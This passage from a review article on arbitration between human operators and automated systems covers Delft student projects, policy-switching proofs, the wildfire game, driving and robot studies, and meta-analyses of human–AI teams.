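When busy spells are short, handing over to the slow human makes things worse even if handovers carry no penalty, because the road usually clears before the human has recovered. When they are long, handing over is still worthwhile, but preparing the human beforehand would save another 16.3 per spell. A rule that includes attention in its state can weigh this saving against the penalty for alerting the human early, provided that the system can predict the busy spell.

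### Two student projects at Delft

Two bachelor's students at Delft University of Technology modelled this kind of preparation as part of MEDIATOR, a European project on deciding whether the driver or the car should be in control. Both included in the state a "time to driver fitness", which is how long the person needs before being able to drive. Each compared a hand-written decision tree with a deep Q-network, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to estimate the value of each action.

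Bakos, in *Optimizing driving entity switching of semi-automated vehicles under automation degradation*, studied a car whose automation can fail suddenly or reach the edge of the conditions it can handle. The arbiter can suggest a switch, enforce one, stop the car at the roadside or do nothing. A distracted driver needs 5 or 10 steps of preparation, and accepts a suggestion 80% of the time. The table gives results over 5,000 simulated journeys for each method:

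| | Decision tree | First deep Q-network | Second deep Q-network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journeys ending in an accident | 1.3% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Journeys completed | 17.6% | 6.4% | 0.08% |
| Enforced switches to the human that the driver had approved | 100% | 22% | 58% |

The second network looks nearly as safe as the tree, but it completed almost no journeys. It seems to have avoided accidents largely by stopping at the roadside, where most of its unfinished journeys must have ended. Only 57% of its emergency stops met the study's criteria for a correct stop.

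Bakos tried more than 200 training set-ups and concludes that a deep Q-network with rewards chosen by intuition can't learn a suitable policy for this problem. However, the tree also earned more total reward than the networks, so they failed to find a better policy that existed under the same rewards. The training method may explain this failure better than the rewards do. The tree had perfect information in a simulation built by its own author. Bakos expects it to fail badly with noisy measurements but didn't test this.

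In *Reinforcement Learning approach for decision-making in driver control shifting for semi-autonomous driving*, Latoškinas studied requests from the driver to change the level of automation. Over a million simulated journeys, the deep Q-network took an average of 4.52 seconds to satisfy a request, compared with 5 seconds for the tree. In rare cases it did worse than the tree. Its longest wait was 63 seconds, compared with 40, and it left two requests unsatisfied.

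Neither method made an unsafe switch, because fixed rules determined which level was safe and the arbiter could switch only to that one. The network had to learn when to switch, wait or prepare the driver, whereas in the study by Bakos it also had to learn which switches were dangerous. The tasks differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests using fixed rules for the safety limits and leaving the timing to the learner.

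Both models assume that the car knows exactly how long the driver needs. A real car would have to estimate this from the driver's behaviour. Some evidence suggests that such observations are useful. Zhao and Gershon (2026), in *From Prediction to Design*, predicted transfers of control between drivers and automation with 78% accuracy from the surroundings alone, 86% after adding the vehicle's movements and 92% after also adding the driver's behaviour. But predicting that a driver will take over is different from predicting whether they will drive well afterwards.

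### Avoiding needless transfers

A system can reduce the operator's workload by asking for help less often. Wolter and Gomaa (2025), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Autonomous Systems*, observe that machines often hand over control for the same few reasons. If a system can predict what the operator would do, it may be able to fix a recurring fault itself.

In one study, 30 people without specialist knowledge tried to repair a simulated industrial vacuum cleaner with 20 sensors and 26 possible actions. Excluding unusually long and unsuccessful attempts left 570 sequences of sensor readings and repairs, with an average of 12.8 steps. A neural network trained on these sequences learned to predict the next step. Starting from the fault alone, the network read sensors until it chose a repair. It solved 5 of the 20 faults (25%), compared with about 3% for random choice.

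The network's first repair didn't solve the other 15 faults. Let S be the benefit of avoiding a transfer and W the harm from a wrong repair. If all the faults are equally common, letting the network try first is worthwhile only if 0.25 × S exceeds 0.75 × W, so W must be less than a third of S. That may be true of a vacuum cleaner that changes the wrong setting, but not of a car. The network could be useful at a higher W if it acted alone only on faults that it usually solves and passed the rest to the operator with its sensor readings. Wolter and Gomaa also propose using it to suggest the next step to an operator who is stuck, but they didn't test whether either use reduces the number of transfers or the operator's workload.

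## Performance against full autonomy and manual control

Trading control requires an arbitration rule, handovers and an operator on call, so it is only worthwhile if it performs better than leaving one party in charge throughout. In theory, the right rule never does worse than full autonomy or manual control. Experiments with real people are scarcer, and their results are mixed.

### What the best rule guarantees

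"Always human" and "always machine" are themselves arbitration rules, so the best rule's total cost can't be higher than that of either one. This is true even when the total includes control and switching costs, and however badly the human or the machine drives.

However, the guarantee applies to the drivers in the model, and the real ones may differ. In the earlier example with short busy spells, a designer who assumes that the human is ready at once expects to save 3.0 by handing over for each spell. If the human needs three steps to recover, each handover loses 7.5, and full autonomy would have been better. Estimating π_H from manual driving can lead to this mistake, because someone who drives the whole way never has to take over.

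### Choosing whoever would finish more cheaply alone

A stronger result holds for a specific rule, μ. Let V_H(s) be the expected discounted cost if the human takes every step from state s onwards, and V_M(s) the same for the machine, both including control costs. In each state, μ gives control to the human or the machine, whichever has the lower value. If handovers add no cost, the expected discounted cost under μ is no higher than under the human or the machine alone, whatever the starting state.

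To prove this, let m(s) be the smaller of V_H(s) and V_M(s), and take a state where the human's value is the smaller. Write c(s, H) for the expected cost of one step with the human in charge. By the Bellman equation,

m(s) = V_H(s) = c(s, H) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, H) · V_H(s′) ≥ c(s, H) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, H) · m(s′)

The inequality holds because m is never larger than V_H. Its right-hand side is the cost of following the rule for one step and then letting the cheaper driver finish alone, so this plan costs at most m(s). The same argument works where the machine's value is smaller. Repeating it at the next state shows that following the rule for two steps, and then letting the cheaper driver finish, costs no more than following it for one. After n steps, the part where one driver finishes alone counts only γⁿ as much. In the limit that part vanishes, which leaves the cost of following the rule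 for ever:

V_μ(s) ≤ min( V_H(s), V_M(s) ) for every state s

Chang (2021), in *On-line Policy Iteration with Policy Switching for Markov Decision Processes*, calls this kind of rule "policy switching" and credits the result to a 2004 paper by Chang, Givan and Chong. The result holds for any number of policies.

The rule can still miss most of the benefit of trading. The table gives discounted costs on the clear-or-busy road with free handovers and γ = 0.9:

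| | Starting on a clear road | Starting on a busy road |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 19.3 | 40.7 |
| Human alone | 18.2 | 21.8 |
| Machine when clear, human when busy | 8.0 | 17.0 |

Policy switching never uses the machine, because the human would do better over the rest of the drive from either state. The rule compares the drivers as if whoever takes this step must also take all later ones, so the machine's weakness on busy stretches counts against it even on a clear road. With γ = 0.8, later busy stretches count for less, and the rule does trade control.

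The 2021 paper avoids this by repeating the comparison. Its algorithm starts from any rule for choosing the driver and, in each state it visits, compares the rules that differ from the current one only in that state. Starting from manual control, on the first clear stretch it would compare 18.2 with 8.0 and adopt the better rule. Chang proves that the rule never gets worse in any state. If every state can be reached from every other, the algorithm finds the best rule in a finite time. It needs a simulator that includes the human.

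The proof fails at the inequality when switching has a cost, because replacing V_H(s′) with m(s′) assumes that the machine can take over in state s′ without one. Suppose γ = 0.8 and each handover costs x = 10. Starting on a busy road with the human already in charge, the rule costs 13.7, compared with 11.4 for the human alone. Starting on a clear road with the machine in charge, it costs 6.8, compared with 6.7 for the machine alone.

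Including the previous controller in the state, as in the combined process, solves this. "Human from now on" then has cost V_H(s) if the human already has control and V_H(s) + x otherwise. Such policies are ordinary policies of the combined process, so the theorem applies to them. The resulting rule hands over control only if the other driver, finishing alone, would save more than x. In the example, the human takes over at the first busy stretch and keeps control, and the cost of starting on a clear road with the machine in control falls to 6.1.

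### A rule that is worse than both drivers

Without such a comparison, trading control can perform far worse than leaving either the human or the machine in control throughout. One example is a corridor of five cells, numbered −2 to 2, with an exit at each end. Every step costs 1. The human always steps left and the machine always steps right, so either one alone, starting from cell 0, exits in two steps.

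If the arbitration rule picks the human at 0 and the machine at −1, the human steps from 0 to −1, the machine steps back to 0, and the pair never gets out. With γ = 0.9, the discounted cost from cell 0 is 1.9 for either driver alone and 10 for the team. Picking the driver by coin toss at every step would be better, since the team would then exit after four steps on average.

Both drivers are competent, and a rule that looks only at the present step gives no basis for choosing between them, because every step carries the same penalty. A confidence threshold could produce the loop if the machine's confidence were above the threshold at −1 and below it at 0. Policy switching avoids the loop because, from −1, the human would finish in one step and the machine in three. The study by Chiou and colleagues found a similar problem, in which operators and software kept taking control back from each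 other, although the two had different goals.

### The wildfire experiment

UCRL2-MC, joint triage training and the version of Flip-Team in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* all had lower costs in simulation than the human or the machine alone. Tuned rules beat the fixed ones in 14 of the 19 YRC-Bench environments. All of these tests used simulated humans or experts. The largest experiment with real people, the wildfire game of Straitouri and colleagues, had 1,600 participants.

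The game takes place on a 10 × 10 map of forest tiles. At each step, fire may spread from burning tiles to their healthy neighbours, and it spreads more easily to tiles with more trees. The player then puts out one burning tile. A burning tile left alone burns out after three steps. The score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end, so the cost is essentially the number of tiles that catch fire.

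The machine is a deep Q-network trained on 150,000 games. It scores the burning tiles, which are the possible actions, and the player chooses among those scoring roughly within ε of the best. Each participant played ten games at various settings of ε, with 400 games at each setting.

This isn't strict trading, but ε = 0 is almost full autonomy and ε = 1 is full human choice. In between, the system behaves rather like a confidence threshold. The machine in effect makes the choice when no other tile scores close to the best, and otherwise the human chooses among the top-scoring tiles.

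The best results came at ε of about 0.1, where supported players achieved a total reward 29.65% better than people playing unaided and 2.31% better than the machine alone. The reward is negative, so these percentages are best read as reductions in tiles lost. On that reading, the machine alone lost about 28% fewer tiles than unaided people, and adding a human increased that reduction by less than two percentage points.

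The advantage over full autonomy is statistically significant (p = 0.01) for ε from 0.08 to 0.12, but it calls for caution because the researchers compared about 40 values and tested the best range on the same data, which tends to exaggerate its advantage. Each person also played ten games, which a plain t-test treats as independent. Still, several values outperformed both full autonomy and manual control, and simulations before the study had already pointed to values below 0.3. A new experiment with ε fixed at 0.1 in advance would settle the question.

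The network received the full state of the game, so the players had no private information and must have improved on its ranking of tiles it scored as nearly equal. Comparing their choices with random choices from the same sets would test this directly. Because someone has to choose a tile at every step, the system saves no human time. It is better than full autonomy only if saving perhaps one tile per game is worth a person's attention for the whole game.

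### Experiments in which control changed hands

The robot-arm study by Zhou and colleagues tested strict trading against both full autonomy and manual control. On the real arm, its complete-takeover rule succeeded significantly more often than either the pretrained model alone or the unaided joystick. In simulation it also beat the model, but the paper does not report a significant gain in success over the joystick there. People intervened for less than half of the task time, although they presumably had to watch the rest of the time. The study is small, but it is the most direct evidence here that real people and a machine can do better by taking turns than either can alone.

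*A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) reports a different result for a two-armed construction robot. People either controlled both arms throughout or interpreted the target and made the coarse movements, leaving the precise parts to the robot. Dividing the work this way was faster and succeeded more often than full human control, which rarely succeeded, but a fully automatic program did best. The tests took place in a calibrated laboratory under conditions fixed in advance, so human judgement could add little. The order might change on a building site where the target isn't quite where the plan puts it.

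Two other studies compared trading with sharing. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, had 24 drivers use a simulated two-way road with slower traffic to overtake. In the traded mode, the driver gained full control of the steering by applying more than a small force to the wheel, and the software gradually regained it once the driver had let go for a second. In the shared mode, the driver and the software both applied force to the wheel continuously. Once in every automated trial, the software silently steered towards a motorcyclist, and only the driver could prevent a crash.

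Drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations later under traded control than under shared control, and came 0.35 standard deviations closer in time to a collision. They also steered with more force. The smoothness of the drive and conflict at the wheel did not differ clearly. Some of the difference in reaction time may come from how the study measured it. In the shared mode, the measured reaction time ended when the driver's force opposed the software's, which could happen before the driver had noticed anything if their hands were already holding the wheel steady. The difference in time to collision doesn't depend on that definition, but it is smaller and only just significant (p = 0.03). George and colleagues also note that neither mode was state of the art, and that the traded mode gave no warnings.

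The study can't show how traded control ranks against full autonomy or manual control. Every automated trial was designed so that full autonomy would hit the motorcyclist, and the manual trial contained no comparable failure.

Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing but Not Caring*, found no difference between the two approaches. People wearing headsets guided a simulated robot along a forest path with a one-second delay on their commands. The robot could navigate but couldn't detect pools of toxic waste. With switching, the person pressed a button to take over completely. With sharing, the person shifted the robot's planned path sideways and the robot kept driving. A second experiment added the task of spotting animals. Each experiment had 20 participants, and lower numbers are better in every row:

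| | Switching | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: time (s) | 287 | 283 |
| First experiment: toxic exposure | 53.3 | 55.4 |
| First experiment: reported workload | 50.9 | 48.5 |
| Second experiment: time (s) | 335 | 324 |
| Second experiment: toxic exposure | 79.3 | 72.7 |
| Second experiment: reported workload | 50.3 | 50.6 |

None of these differences is significant. The researchers calculated Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are if the two methods differ with how likely they are if the methods are equally good. Most were around 0.2, meaning that the data were about five times as likely if the methods were equally good. The support for no difference was weaker for exposure in the second experiment, where the factor was 0.35. Preferences split 11 to 9 in favor of switching in the first experiment and 10 to 10 in the second. Neither experiment tested the joystick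 alone or the robot alone, so these results don't show whether either method was better than manual control or full autonomy.

A much larger body of research compares people, AI and the two together on other tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. This fits the wildfire study, where most of the improvement over unaided people came from the machine. Picking the better of two noisy averages slightly inflates that benchmark, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap.

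Few of these experiments resemble traded control. According to *Choose Your Agent* (2026), only a small subset of the more than 100 experiments in an earlier meta-analysis by the same team involved structured delegation of decisions. In most, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, which is closer to traded control. They caution that this pattern doesn't show that dividing the work caused the better results, since studies that divide it may differ in other ways.

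### What a fair comparison needs

Many studies leave out one of the two limits, and so can't show complementarity. As with the confidence scores earlier, a fair comparison also includes random switching with the same human share and about as many handovers. On the clear-or-busy road with x = 2, this would mean changing driver with probability 0.1 at every step, whatever the road is like:

| | Human's share of steps | Cost per step |
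|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | 0% | 3 |
| Random switching | 50% | 2.7 |
| Manual control | 100% | 2 |
| Best long-run rule | 50% | 1.45 |

The best rule saves 1.25 per step compared with random switching, entirely because it hands over control at the right moments. It saves only 0.55 per step compared with manual control. The second comparison determines whether trading is worthwhile, because a badly tuned rule could beat random switching and still do worse than manual control.

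The table counts the human's time only while the human is driving, but an operator who must watch the machine is not free to do anything else. If each step of watching adds 0.5 to the cost, the same as a step of driving, the cost of the best rule rises to 1.70. Trading is still better than manual control here, but only because it produces better driving. Researchers should measure the burden on the operator as well as the share of control. *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* assesses them separately, with one measure of who controls each part of the task and a questionnaire on how demanding people found it.

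Failures in a study should also be about as rare as in real use. In the driving study, each automated trial lasted about 103 seconds and contained one failure, and the researchers had warned participants that the system might cause collisions. Drivers who expect a failure every two minutes are likely to be more alert than commuters who haven't seen one for months.

The experiment must also be large enough to detect the difference. At the usual standards of 5% significance and 80% power, detecting a rise in success from 70% to 80% takes about 290 independent attempts per condition, while detecting a rise from 97% to 98% takes about 3,800. When systems are already good, a study of 20 people can therefore miss a benefit that would matter over millions of journeys.

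Designers should choose the threshold or cost settings on one set of people and test them on another. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of research on chess, says studies should also report how well each partner performs alone and which decisions each one makes. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a result would still hold after the machine improves.

### When the machine is better almost everywhere

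Trading control can stop being worthwhile while the human is still the better driver. Suppose better training makes the machine careless less often on the busy road. With x = 2, full autonomy becomes the best option once the machine is careless on less than 29% of busy steps. The human is careless on 20% of them, but the difference is too small to justify the human's time and the handovers.

A machine that has a lower expected cost than the human from every state when driving alone may still benefit from help. The earlier table with γ = 0.9 shows this effect with the roles reversed. The human was the better solo driver from both starting points, yet adding the machine cut the cost from a clear road by more than half. If handovers add no cost, full autonomy is the best rule unless there is a state in which one step by the human, with the machine driving afterwards, lowers the expected cost.

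A better position can give the human an advantage even when the machine is just as skilled. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a maze game in which a language model and a person each have a piece, and the first piece to reach the target wins for both. Only one piece moves per turn, and the model decides which. The person's piece starts two steps closer to the target than the model's, two steps further away, or at the same distance.

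Three of the four models solved at least 98% of mazes alone. These models made the first move themselves at least 95% of the time when the person's route was no shorter than their own, and gave it to the person in 77.5–82.5% of games when the person's route was shorter. Giving the person the first move in those games cuts the minimum length from seven turns to five, though the model could have reached the target without help.

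The fourth model, Command R, solved only 22% of mazes alone. It let the person move on roughly 60–65% of turns, regardless of which piece was closer. Even when the person started five steps from the target, with ten turns available, the team finished 45% of games. The share of human control alone would not have revealed this difference, because a model may hand over control often for good reasons or because it cannot find a route. The human players were four of the paper's authors, and Li and colleagues treat the results as descriptive.

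Real tasks rarely show so plainly who is better placed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 meta-analysis, combinations beat the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations when that partner was the human, and fell short of it by 0.54 when it was the AI. Some simple arithmetic helps to explain the second figure. Suppose the machine is wrong in a share e of cases, the human corrects a share r of those errors, and the human spoils a share f of the machine's correct decisions. Then

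team accuracy − machine accuracy = e · r − (1 − e) · f

If the human corrects 60% of the machine's errors, the limits are:

| Machine's error rate | Most that the human can add | Share of good decisions the human can spoil before the team does worse |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 points | 15% |
| 5% | 3 points | 3.2% |
| 1% | 0.6 points | 0.6% |

A person who spoils 2% of good decisions improves the first two machines but makes the third worse, even though the person's skill is the same in each case. The same problem affects arbitration rules, because as the states that need a human become rarer, even a low false-alarm rate makes most handovers unnecessary. As in the mountain road example, a human may still be worthwhile if the rare errors are serious enough.

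The correction rate r may fall as well. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) analyse seven clinical case studies and describe a "dominance trap", in which people become less willing to correct an algorithm that has a strong advantage over them. Their formal results concern single decisions where both opinions are available, but the trap seems at least as likely in traded control, where an operator may go for hours without being needed. They also find that people who rely too heavily on an algorithm can still improve on it if the two tend to make different errors.

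Shoresh (2024) recounts in *Modeling the Centaur* that in chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008, teams of people and programs outperformed both the best people and the best programs, even though the programs were already superhuman. Programs have become much stronger since then. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* describes a moving boundary between decisions where combining a person and a program still helps and decisions where the stronger of the two does at least as well alone.

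Shoresh simulated chess teams in which a selector chooses, move by move, between Maia, a network that imitates human players, and Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. The potential gain from choosing well was high. A network trained by reinforcement learning, with no chess expertise, chose better than an expert. When one player was much stronger, it was harder to identify when the weaker one had the better move.
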